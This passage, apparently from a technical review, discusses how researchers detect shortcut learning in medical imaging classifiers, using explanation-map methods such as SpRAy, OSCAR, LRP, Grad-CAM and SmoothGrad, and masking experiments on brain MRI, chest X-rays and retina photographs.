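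For the Fisher vector model, the eigenvalues of the horse maps jumped after the third and fourth values. The four groups corresponded to a horse with its rider, a watermark in an upright photograph, a watermark in a wide photograph, and the wooden hurdles of a riding competition. The deep network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs. The four groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector model classified the photographs, rather than from obvious differences between them.

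With SpRAy, the researchers also found that their deep network had learned to use the padding in aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when inspecting maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network required square images, so software had padded the edges of the photographs, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets, where jumps in the eigenvalues can help to rank classes for closer inspection.

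In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy to 226 scans of 117 people with Alzheimer's disease and 226 scans of 219 controls. The scans measured R2\*, the rate at which the MRI signal decays, which rises with the amount of iron in grey matter. A network trained on skull-stripped scans was 77.0% accurate, and another, trained on whole-head scans with a reward for relevance inside the brain, was 75.9% accurate. Despite the similar accuracy, only the second network's maps formed groups that roughly matched the diagnoses, and only after alignment to a template. One group contained only patients, another mostly controls, and a third was mixed.

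Alignment had the opposite effect on the skull-stripped network. Its original maps fell into groups that seemed to reflect brain volume and the outline left by skull-stripping, but these groups merged after alignment. Alignment, the standard second step of an atlas analysis, can therefore hide a shortcut that depends on the size or position of the brain, so it's worth running SpRAy on both the original and the aligned maps.

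SpRAy does not determine which groups are suspicious. A group that matches the diagnosis could reflect the disease or a scanner used mostly for patients with the disease. If the model uses the same shortcut in every scan, the maps may all form one group, which looks reassuring. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label images by whether they contained a shortcut, and found that it struggled with complex features and with shortcuts present in all but a few images.

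### Comparing a diagnostic model with a model trained to predict sex

When researchers suspect that a diagnostic model uses a particular attribute as a shortcut, they can train a separate model to predict that attribute and check whether both models rely on the same regions. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* did this for sex and race in Alzheimer's disease. One of its networks predicted sex from the ADNI scans with F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) of 0.91 for women and 0.93 for men.

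The researchers then trained diagnostic models on biased data, in which most people with Alzheimer's disease were of one sex and most healthy people of the other. The test data had the opposite imbalance, and performance fell well below that of a baseline model whose training and test data had similar proportions. The researchers found it hard to see a common pattern in the Grad-CAM maps, so they aligned them to an atlas, ranked the regions in each map by average value, and averaged the ranks over all the people tested. This gave each model a profile *r*. They then subtracted the baseline model's profile from the other two:

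B = r(biased model) − r(baseline model)

P = r(sex model) − r(baseline model)

If the biased model uses sex, the regions that gain importance in B should also gain importance in P. With a ResNet50 network, the rank correlations between B and P were 0.85 and 0.59 for two datasets biased by sex, and 0.32 for one biased by race. With a SwinTransformer, a different type of network, they were 0.66 and 0.67 for the datasets biased by sex, and 0.08 for the one biased by race.

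These correlations are inflated because both differences subtract the same baseline. Even if the three profiles were unrelated and had the same spread, B and P would have a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test that accounted for the shared baseline. Only the first sex-biased dataset gave a significant result with both networks. The race result for the SwinTransformer was also significant, although its correlation was only 0.08, possibly because a two-sided test also detects unusually low correlations.

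### OSCAR and partial correlation

The same group's later method, OSCAR, handles the baseline differently. It compares the model under test (TS) with a model trained to predict the sensitive attribute (SA) and with a balanced model (BA). The balanced model makes the same diagnosis as the test model, but its training data contain little or no association between the diagnosis and the attribute. Each model's profile is the median rank of every region across the test images. The pairwise correlation, r(TS, SA), measures how similarly the test model and the attribute model rank the regions. The partial correlation removes the part of this similarity that the balanced model can account for:

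ρ = [ r(TS, SA) − r(TS, BA) × r(SA, BA) ] / √( [1 − r(TS, BA)²] × [1 − r(SA, BA)²] )

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* calculates the same quantity in two steps. It predicts the TS and SA profiles from the BA profile by linear regression, then correlates the residuals. Another measure, the deviation-based correlation, adjusts only the test model's profile.

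Suppose an atlas has five regions and a researcher wants to test two diagnostic models, A and B. In these invented rankings, 1 is the most important region:

| Region | Balanced model | Sex model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Temporal cortex | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Frontal cortex | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cerebellum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Brainstem | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

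For five regions without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/20, where *d* is the difference between two models' ranks for a region. Model A's ranks differ from the sex model's by −2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The squares add up to 8, so the correlation is 0.6. Model B's ranks differ by 2, 1, −1, −1 and −1. These squares also add up to 8, so the pairwise correlation is the same and cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

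Their relationship to the balanced model can. The sex model's correlation with the balanced model is 0.7, Model A's is 0.9 and Model B's is −0.1. The partial correlations are:

Model A: (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.7) / √(0.19 × 0.51) = −0.10

Model B: (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7) / √(0.99 × 0.51) = 0.94

Model A resembles the sex model only because both resemble the balanced model. Model B differs from the balanced model in much the same way as the sex model does, which is what we would expect if Model B used sex as a shortcut.

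OSCAR also gives each region a contribution score, the product of the two models' standardised residuals. For Model B, the hippocampus has the highest score, 38% of the total, even though Model B ranks it last. Both Model B and the sex model rank it lower than the balanced model would predict, so their residuals have the same sign and the product is positive. A bright region on a map of these scores may therefore be one that the model relies on little.

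### What OSCAR found

The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and ADNI brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex). They trained each test model on strongly biased data. In ADNI, 1,318 of the 1,347 training scans came from healthy women or from men with Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for the faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

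The more convincing evidence comes from varying the bias. The researchers retrained the models on data with a growing share of images that broke the link between label and attribute, up to 40% for the faces and X-rays. The partial correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while accuracy in the worst-served group rose. It also fell for the brain scans as the bias weakened. Yet a simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of a face model almost equally well whether the model's training data were balanced (AUC 0.97) or heavily biased (0.98). The partial correlation followed the strength of the shortcut even though the amount of information about gender inside the model hardly changed.

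OSCAR's p-values are less trustworthy because they come from shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats the regions as interchangeable. Neighbouring parts of the brain tend to have similar values, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes them more alike. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* explains that this similarity reduces the number of independent observations, which makes chance associations look stronger.

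A common remedy is the spin test, which projects a map of the cortex onto a sphere and rotates it at random, so that most neighbours stay together. In simulations by Bazinet, Liu and Misic (*The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, 2025), the test had a false positive rate of 5%, as intended, for maps created on a sphere, but a higher rate for maps created on the folded surface of a brain, because the projection distorts distances. The test also covers only the cortex, while the ADNI analysis included deeper structures.

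OSCAR's contribution scores can also be used to adjust a trained model. The researchers subtracted the scores for similarity to the balanced model from those for similarity to the attribute model, and scaled the result to a value *w* between −1 and 1 for each location. They then multiplied the features at that location, just before the network's final pooling step, by:

weight = 1 − s × w

The strength *s* has one setting for suspect locations, where *w* is positive, and another for locations associated with the task. The researchers chose both settings on three quarters of the test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters. The table shows the accuracy in whichever of the four combinations of label and attribute the model handled worst:

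| Data and network | Unadjusted | OSCAR weights | Shuffled weights, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large gain for faces makes sense because hair and facial features are in different places. In the X-rays, signs of sex and of fluid around the lungs may overlap, so reducing the weight on a location can remove both. The researchers did not try the adjustment on brain scans, where it would require transforming the weights to fit each person's anatomy.

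Researchers could make a similar comparison in the hypothetical story-listening study. They would train one model to distinguish people who followed the story well from those who did not, and a balanced model on patients and controls who had followed it equally well. A high partial correlation would strengthen the suspicion that the diagnostic model detects attention. However, OSCAR requires researchers to name the attribute in advance, and a shortcut that affects only a few people might not show up in its medians.

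### From shared regions to learned features

Two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease might use the hippocampus because the disease has shrunk it, while a model that predicts sex might use it because its size differs between men and women. Their profiles would then agree even if the diagnostic model did not use sex. Comparing profiles can also miss a real shortcut, because a cue spread over the whole brain, such as overall size, may leave no distinctive regional pattern. Hofmann and colleagues note that LRP maps do not show which biological feature a highlighted voxel represents.

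Concept relevance propagation (CRP) partly separates features that share a region. It works like LRP but lets relevance pass only through a chosen channel, the part of a hidden layer that produces one feature map. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ can stand in for two channels. Under the epsilon rule, the language response's total of −6 was made up of −2 through h₁ and −4 through h₂. The combined map does not show this split.

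Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, applied CRP to the iron-sensitive scans described above because, on standard anatomical scans, a map cannot show whether a network used shrinkage or a change in signal intensity. Their network had a balanced accuracy of 75.6%. They made a separate map for each of the eight channels in its last convolutional layer and compared patients with controls in the basal ganglia, deep structures where iron builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

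The four most important channels all had high relevance in or next to the basal ganglia. In the most important one, relevance on the left was higher in controls (0.0129) than in patients (0.0077), but in the second it was higher in patients (0.0072) than in controls (0.0025). Tinauer and colleagues suggest that the first channel responds to low R2\* values and the second to high ones. An ordinary LRP map would have added the relevance from both channels together.

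Direct measurements support part of this account, since patients had higher R2\* values in the basal ganglia. But it is still the researchers' interpretation, because CRP shows where a channel's relevance goes, and people must work out what the channel detects. On the right side, the most important channel had about the same relevance in both groups, even though the difference in R2\* there (1.4 per second) was nearly as large as on the left (1.8 per second). Iron alone therefore does not explain why that channel separated the groups on only one side.

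## How often do explanation maps mislead?

An explanation map can mislead in two ways. In a false alarm, the map marks a region that carries no information about the diagnosis, and a researcher mistakes it for a sign of disease or a shortcut. In a miss, the model uses a shortcut that the map does not show. Researchers can count these errors only if they know what information the model uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary diagnostic network. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of methods for volumetric scans, most studies judge their maps by eye or rely on expert interpretation.

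Some researchers have avoided the problem by planting a feature in the images or constructing a label whose source they know. Error rates varied across their experiments. In the largest test on brain scans, the share of maps with a false alarm ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the method and the brain region.

### Regions that only cancel noise

A map can cause a false alarm even when it describes the model correctly. This happens with a suppressor, a feature that has no association with the diagnosis but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

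Suppose a model receives two fMRI measurements. The first, *x₁*, comes from a language area, and the second, *x₂*, comes from one of the fluid-filled ventricles. Breathing changes both by the same amount, *n*. The language area also contains a signal *s*, which is +1 in patients and −1 in controls:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Patients and controls breathe alike, so *x₂* alone has an AUC of 0.5. If *n* follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2, *x₁* alone has an AUC of Φ(2 / (2√2)), or about 0.76. A linear model that uses both computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error for one person is:

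s − f = (1 − w₁)s − (w₁ + w₂)n

Because *s* and *n* are independent, the average squared error is:

(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)² × Var(n)

Neither term can be negative, so the error is smallest when both are zero, which requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model is therefore f = x₁ − x₂ = s, which separates the groups perfectly. It weights the ventricle as heavily as the language area, although the ventricle contains no information about the diagnosis. If the ventricle measurement had noise of its own, its best weight would be smaller but not zero.

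A patient with n = −2 has measurements of −1 and −2. Gradient times input gives −1 for the language area and +2 for the ventricle, so the map shows the ventricle as the only evidence for the diagnosis. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, LRP with the epsilon rule and Shapley values with absent inputs set to 0 all give the same numbers because the model is linear, so comparing the methods would not reveal the mistake.

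Deleting the ventricle from the model would not reveal this either, because the AUC would fall from 1 to 0.76. The model relies on the ventricle, but the ventricle is neither a shortcut nor a sign of disease. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers have no reason to correct a model that uses a suppressor in this way, and that doing so could make the model less accurate.

Testing each feature separately helps. Clark and colleagues point to a method called Pattern, which computes the covariance between each feature and a linear model's score. Here the covariance is 1 for the language area and 0 for the ventricle. The test is less conclusive for a deep network, because two regions can be informative together even if neither is informative alone.

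### Early tests with random networks and planted shortcuts

The first widely used check on explanation maps tested whether they depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the later layers were random.

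Hofmann and colleagues note that untrained networks are often sensitive to strong contrast in an image, so they can produce a convincing map without having learned anything. Leonardsen and colleagues checked for this by comparing their dementia maps with those of an untrained network.

A map that passes the randomisation check changes with the network, but it may still mark the wrong place. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with planted shortcuts, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would alert someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were unreliable, especially for the blur, which has no clear location. Some maps also appeared to show that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not. Later experiments have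 measured both missed shortcuts and false alarms in more detail.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In their 2026 experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats, using 4,800 pictures of each. They prepared three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark at the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, the researchers trained 25 networks, and they tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The average AUCs were:

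| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row show shortcut learning. They performed best when the watermark predicted the animal and worst when it no longer did.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, LRP with the epsilon rule, LRP with the alpha-beta rule, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark area was as important as the average for the whole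 picture.

The ratio was about 2 for watermarked pictures in all three groups of networks, and about 1 for the same pictures without the watermark. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 gives it about a quarter of the total importance. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. An edge detector, which involves no network, marked the watermark in much the same way.

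The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% or 3%. These last figures somewhat understate the effect of training, because the calculation included pictures without a watermark. For LRP with the epsilon rule, the watermark's presence explained 70% of the variation among the confounded and balanced networks, and training explained 3%, a tenth of what remained. All five methods gave slightly higher ratios for the confounded networks. But a researcher with only one network would see a bright watermark and could not tell whether the network's training was confounded or balanced.

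Training explained more of the variation, up to 33%, when the comparison included networks trained without watermarks. But the difference was in the wrong direction, since these networks' maps highlighted the watermark more strongly than the maps of networks that relied on it. Such maps are not entirely wrong, because the unfamiliar watermark did affect these networks' performance. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the pictures had one. Similarly, an implant that was absent from the training data might change a medical scan's score and appear in the map without being a shortcut.

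The maps in the experiment also missed informative areas. In the confounded collection, a picture without a watermark is probably a cat, so the empty area is as informative as the watermark, but the maps gave it only average importance. Similarly, the maps for the invented one-sided model of the language response were blank for typical patients.

Changing how the software stored brightness could hide a visible watermark from some explanation maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, the networks performed about as well as before. But the SHAP method and LRP with the epsilon rule gave the watermark less importance than the same area in images without it. Both methods depend on a pixel's value as well as its gradient, so a bright watermark coded close to zero receives little importance. Deconvolution and LRP with the alpha-beta rule still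 marked the watermark.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, the researchers made overall brightness the shortcut by darkening half of the animals and lightening half of the vehicles. When brightness no longer predicted the class, the AUC of the confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64. For every method except deconvolution, the importance of brightness in the maps depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whatever the network had learned.

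Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each contribution, which discards its sign. Signed maps might separate confounded networks from balanced ones better, because a watermark should push a confounded network towards "dog" nearly every time but should not consistently push a balanced one towards either animal. The study used only small convolutional networks with default settings, and did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

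The results weaken the best-known success of explanation maps, the discovery of a watermark on horse pictures. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the original study, and those settings highlight a watermark whether or not the network has learned to use it. The original study's cut-and-paste test is better evidence that the horse classifier relied on the watermark.

### Brain scans with a known answer

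A watermark has sharp edges and little in common with a shrunken hippocampus. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested maps on about 45,000 structural scans from UK Biobank without altering the images. Instead, they constructed labels that depend on a single brain region. This is harder than it sounds, because measurements of different regions are correlated. A network asked for the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the size of the ventricles, and a map that marked the ventricles would then be correct. The researchers removed these indirect routes as follows:

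1. Take a measurement of one region, such as the volume of the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain.
2. Collect measurements of many other regions, leaving out any that are closely related to the target.
3. Use principal component analysis to summarise what those measurements have in common, such as overall brain size.
4. Predict the target from these components with a linear regression, and keep only the part that the regression cannot predict.
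5. Train a network to estimate this remainder from the whole scan.

To check the labels, the researchers blacked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks. R² fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate and from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus, but networks still explained 31% of the variation for the brain stem.

The researchers then ranked about 100 brain regions by their values in each map. They counted a hit if the target was among the top three, which would happen about 3% of the time with a random ranking. They counted a false alarm if any value more than 2 cm from the target was higher than 99% of the values in and around the target. The table shows the results for eight targets. The LRP column gives the range across four common combinations of rules.

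| Target | Grad-CAM hits | SmoothGrad hits | LRP false alarms | SmoothGrad false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
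| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM missed the right region in 62% of cases, averaged over the eight targets. Using a finer layer, one layer group earlier, raised its hit rate from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but lowered it from 84% to 8% for the caudate. The four versions of LRP gave false alarms in 36% to 56% of cases on average, compared with 4% for SmoothGrad.

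These results are awkward for the field because brain researchers use Grad-CAM and LRP most. In one literature survey that Siegel and colleagues consulted, Grad-CAM and its relatives appeared in 23 brain-imaging applications and LRP in five. SmoothGrad is not on that survey's list and appears once in a later survey.

SmoothGrad also did well on harder tasks. The researchers defined two "artificial diseases" by combining two brain regions, for example labelling people as patients if they had a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate. They also used a network that estimated the volume of white matter lesions, whose locations differ from person to person. SmoothGrad located the lesions better than the other methods, although its maps of individual people were less precise than for the simpler targets. The general pattern held when the researchers repeated the main analysis with a different type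 of network.

The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs. In 7,769 pictures where people had outlined the main object, LRP and Grad-CAM placed much of their relevance inside the outline, while SmoothGrad placed less there. Siegel and colleagues conclude that developers have tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to objects with clear edges, which many brain structures lack. However, an object's outline is only a rough guide to what a network uses, since the network may also recognise a boat by the water.

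LRP's failures seem to come from the choice of rules. Gradient times input, equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, did well on the brain scans. The versions that failed used the alpha-beta rule or a similar rule that passes on only positive contributions. Siegel and colleagues suspect that these rules shift relevance towards high-contrast boundaries, such as those around the ventricles. Tinauer and colleagues used such a rule in their skull-stripping study, so part of the relevance they found along the brain's outline may come from the method. The accuracy they measured on near-silhouettes is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any map.

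Some of the regions counted as LRP's false alarms may have influenced the network's output, though. The label is what remains of a measurement after subtracting brain-wide influences, so a good network has to estimate those influences too. In the notation of the suppressor example, the target region supplies *x₁*, the rest of the brain supplies *x₂*, and the label is *x₁* − *x₂*. Blacking out *x₁* would reduce R² to zero even if the network made heavy use of *x₂*. The network could plausibly estimate *x₂* from the ventricles, which grow as the brain shrinks. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that in medicine a map should give priority to regions directly related to the label. For someone checking a model for shortcuts, the possibility is a reason to trust SmoothGrad's low false alarm rate a little less, because SmoothGrad may have left out regions that influenced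 the output.

The choice of method can also reverse a study's conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age and compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis to its maps for similar people without the disease. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation suggested that the ventricles contributed more to the estimated age of people with the disease than of the people without it. SmoothGrad, gradient times input and a third method suggested that they contributed less. Siegel and colleagues say that the two results cannot both be true. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and LRP measures contribution, which might explain why they disagree, but it does not explain why gradient times input, which also measures contribution, gave the same result as SmoothGrad.

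SmoothGrad is the best-supported of these methods for locating a feature in a structural scan. The evidence does not cover fMRI, and none of the neural networks tested had learned a shortcut from scanner or recruitment differences. SmoothGrad also measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the input, so it cannot show how much the brain's language network contributed to one person's score.

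### Stable maps can still be wrong

Constructing labels for 45,000 scans is laborious, and researchers would like an easier way to tell whether a map is trustworthy. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven measures of map quality, using eight explanation methods and scans from UK Biobank and ADNI. It checked each measure against voxel-by-voxel comparisons of brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgement. Many common measures had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence, and the type of network often affected them more than the quality of the explanation did. Only robustness did well throughout. It measures how similar the maps are when researchers retrain a network from different random starting weights.

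Low robustness is a good reason to distrust a map, but high robustness is a weaker reason to trust it. An edge detector is perfectly robust because its output doesn't depend on the network. Maps will also agree if all the retrained networks use the same scanner trace. The clinical benchmarks reward plausibility, so they could favour a less accurate map when a model relies on a scanner trace, because an accurate map of that model should look clinically implausible.

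Scanning the same person again, rather than retraining the model, tests whether a map reflects that individual. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on 875 people from ADNI to predict scores on memory and thinking tests from functional connectivity. For each person, they removed one brain network at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. For 74 people, they then compared the results with those from later scans.

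Most of the pattern was common to everyone, and a modest part was specific to the person. The median gap between scans was about two years, so some of the disagreement could reflect real changes in the brain. Even so, a map that highlights the language network in one patient may mostly show what the model does with everyone.

### What maps have recovered

Some of the evidence for explanation maps comes from models of subjects that researchers already understand, such as brain ageing. Hofmann and colleagues trained networks that estimated age with an average error of 3.88 years, and the LRP maps agreed with much of what anatomists know about older brains. The strongest correlation between a region's volume and its relevance in the maps was 0.69, for the right lateral ventricle. In 19 of 25 deeper structures, including the cerebellum and brain stem, a smaller volume was associated with stronger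 evidence for an older age.

The result for the ventricles is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis summed the relevance in each region and a larger ventricle has more voxels to sum. Size cannot explain the results for grey matter, where smaller regions had more relevance. But those correlations could arise even if a map spread its relevance evenly over the brain, because people with a higher predicted age have more relevance overall and also tend to have less grey matter. Comparing people of the same age would be a stricter test. The maps did not match expectations for perivascular spaces, however, so they did not simply confirm everything that was expected.

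Agreement between methods is another argument in their favour. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* applied six methods, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LRP, to a network that predicted protein deposits and other brain pathology from scans. The methods highlighted similar regions, which for three of the conditions overlapped with grey matter differences found by a standard statistical analysis. Methods do not always agree, as the multiple sclerosis case shows, so this agreement is some evidence that the maps are accurate. But the methods could still share an error, such as a preference for high contrast, and several of the six rely on the same gradients.

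LRP has also done well in tests with known answers. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, uses computer-generated pictures of simple objects and questions about them, such as the colour of a particular sphere. The correct map should mark the objects the question is about, and LRP was among the best of the ten methods tested. Samek helped to develop LRP, but the results of Siegel and colleagues on photographs also favour it. Neither result shows that LRP works on brain scans. Clark and colleagues add that benchmarks of this kind can make a method look better than it is if the correct objects also stand out visually.

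The strongest reply is that comparing maps from different models can be informative even when a single map is not. If two networks receive the same scan, a difference between their maps must come from the networks or the randomness of training, not from the scan's contrast or edges. The watermark experiment partly supports this, since all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a shortcut, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. OSCAR's results are more encouraging, because its partial correlation fell as the shortcut weakened.

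The choice of comparison model can reverse the result. Explanation maps gave the watermark less importance in networks that relied on it than in networks that had never seen one, which would have wrongly suggested that the first group did not rely on it. The maps correctly indicated reliance only when the comparison networks had seen the watermark equally often on dogs and cats. Researchers who suspect that a model relies on scanner traces should therefore compare it with one trained on patients and controls from the same mix of scanners, rather than one trained on scans from a single machine.

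## What happens to the prediction when the suspected feature is changed?

A suspicion raised by an explanation map needs a more direct test. Researchers can change the suspected feature in a scan, leave the trained model as it is, and compare the predictions before and after. Any difference must then come from the change to the scan, but it is hard to change one feature without altering anything else.

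### Masking the marked region

The simplest test of this kind is masking, or occlusion. Researchers replace the voxels in the marked region with a fill value and run the scan through the model again.

The result depends on which value replaces the feature. In the small network worked by hand earlier, a person with a tissue loss of 1 and a language response of 2 had a score of −2, or a 12% probability of being a patient. Replacing the language response with 0 raises the score to 3 (95%), while using the average participant's value of 1 raises the score only to 1 (73%). Both replacements reverse the predicted label, but using 0 makes the language response look more influential. Using 0 changes the score by 5, rather than the 6 that gradient times input attributed to the language response, because one hidden unit switches off when the response falls below 0.5.

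Every way of filling the removed region has a drawback. In a skull-stripped scan, zero normally marks the area outside the brain, so a region filled with zeros looks like a hole. *A convolutional neural network-based system to prevent patient misidentification in FDG-PET examinations* used the average value of the whole image, which leaves a uniform block. Random noise, which Leonardsen and colleagues used for their dementia maps, has a texture that tissue lacks. Software can also paint in plausible tissue based on the surroundings, but this may restore the disease signal. If the tissue around a shrunken hippocampus also shows atrophy, the software will probably paint a shrunken hippocampus.

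Masking part of a scan with a block may produce an image unlike anything in the training data. The score might then change because of the block's sharp edges, regardless of what the block covers, or because the masked area looks like damaged tissue. In *DreaMR*, Bedel and Çukur (2023) make a similar criticism of masking in fMRI, where altering one area can make it inconsistent with the rest of the scan.

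Masking random regions of equal size shows how much of the effect comes from masking itself. Suppose masking the marked region changes the score by 0.9 on average, and researchers then mask 199 random regions of the same size and shape. If only three of these change the score at least as much, the permutation formula given earlier yields p = 4/200 = 0.02. If 60 do, p is about 0.3, which is little evidence that the marked region matters more than others of its size. The random regions should lie inside the brain and ideally have a signal strength similar to that of the marked region. Covering empty background changes nothing, so comparing against it would make any marked region look important.

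Recording both the scores and the AUC helps. If masking raises everyone's score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, even though the model may now label every control a patient. If the AUC falls, the region helped the model tell the groups apart.

If masking the marked region changes the model's output clearly more than masking random regions does, the output depends on something in the marked region. That could be the disease signal, a shortcut, or a suppressor such as the ventricle that cancelled breathing noise. If masking has no effect, the model may still use the region, because another region may carry the same information. For example, if a model's score is the maximum of the signals from two areas and those signals are equal, masking either area changes nothing, but masking both removes the signal. Researchers should also mask suspected regions together.

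The PET study retrained its models after masking. Retraining shows whether the rest of the image contains enough information for the task, but not whether the original model used the masked part.

### Keeping only the regions that should be uninformative

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove the region where doctors look for the disease. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. The labels covered five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

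The researchers made five versions of each X-ray: the full image, two versions without the lungs and two with only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them, which hid their shape. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five.

The networks trained on full X-rays were not retrained for this test. For all five conditions, they had a higher AUC on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On images showing only the lungs, cropped along their outline, the AUC was near or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

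This result may be partly due to how unusual the cut-out lungs look. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal features for each full image and its masked versions, using a measure that equals 1 when the features point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for the cut-out lungs. With the rectangle, which keeps some of the surroundings, the similarity was 0.89 and the AUC was much higher. The network may have used something next to the lungs, or it may have performed better because the image was more ordinary.

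When the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs step by step, the AUC for most conditions fell sharply only after the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image. The networks could therefore use areas far from the lungs to rank people with a condition above those without it.

Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs masked did better still. Even with the rectangular mask, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60. The areas outside the lungs therefore contain information about the labels beyond those three variables, but these retrained networks do not show how much of that information the original networks used.

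Some of that information is medically relevant. The heart lies between the lungs, and fluid can collect just outside the masked area. To find out how much disease a doctor could still see, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read 75 images, 15 from each version. The images without the region of interest contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This suggests the networks used cues that doctors do not. However, the resident had practised on only ten images, whereas some of the networks had trained on thousands of masked ones.

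The study also tested networks for glaucoma, an eye disease, on 1,345 photographs of the retina from a collection called Chákṣu. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc. Networks trained and tested on the same version had these AUCs:

| Part of the photograph shown | AUC |
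|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| No disc, removed along its outline | 0.58 |
| No disc, removed as a rectangle | 0.44 |

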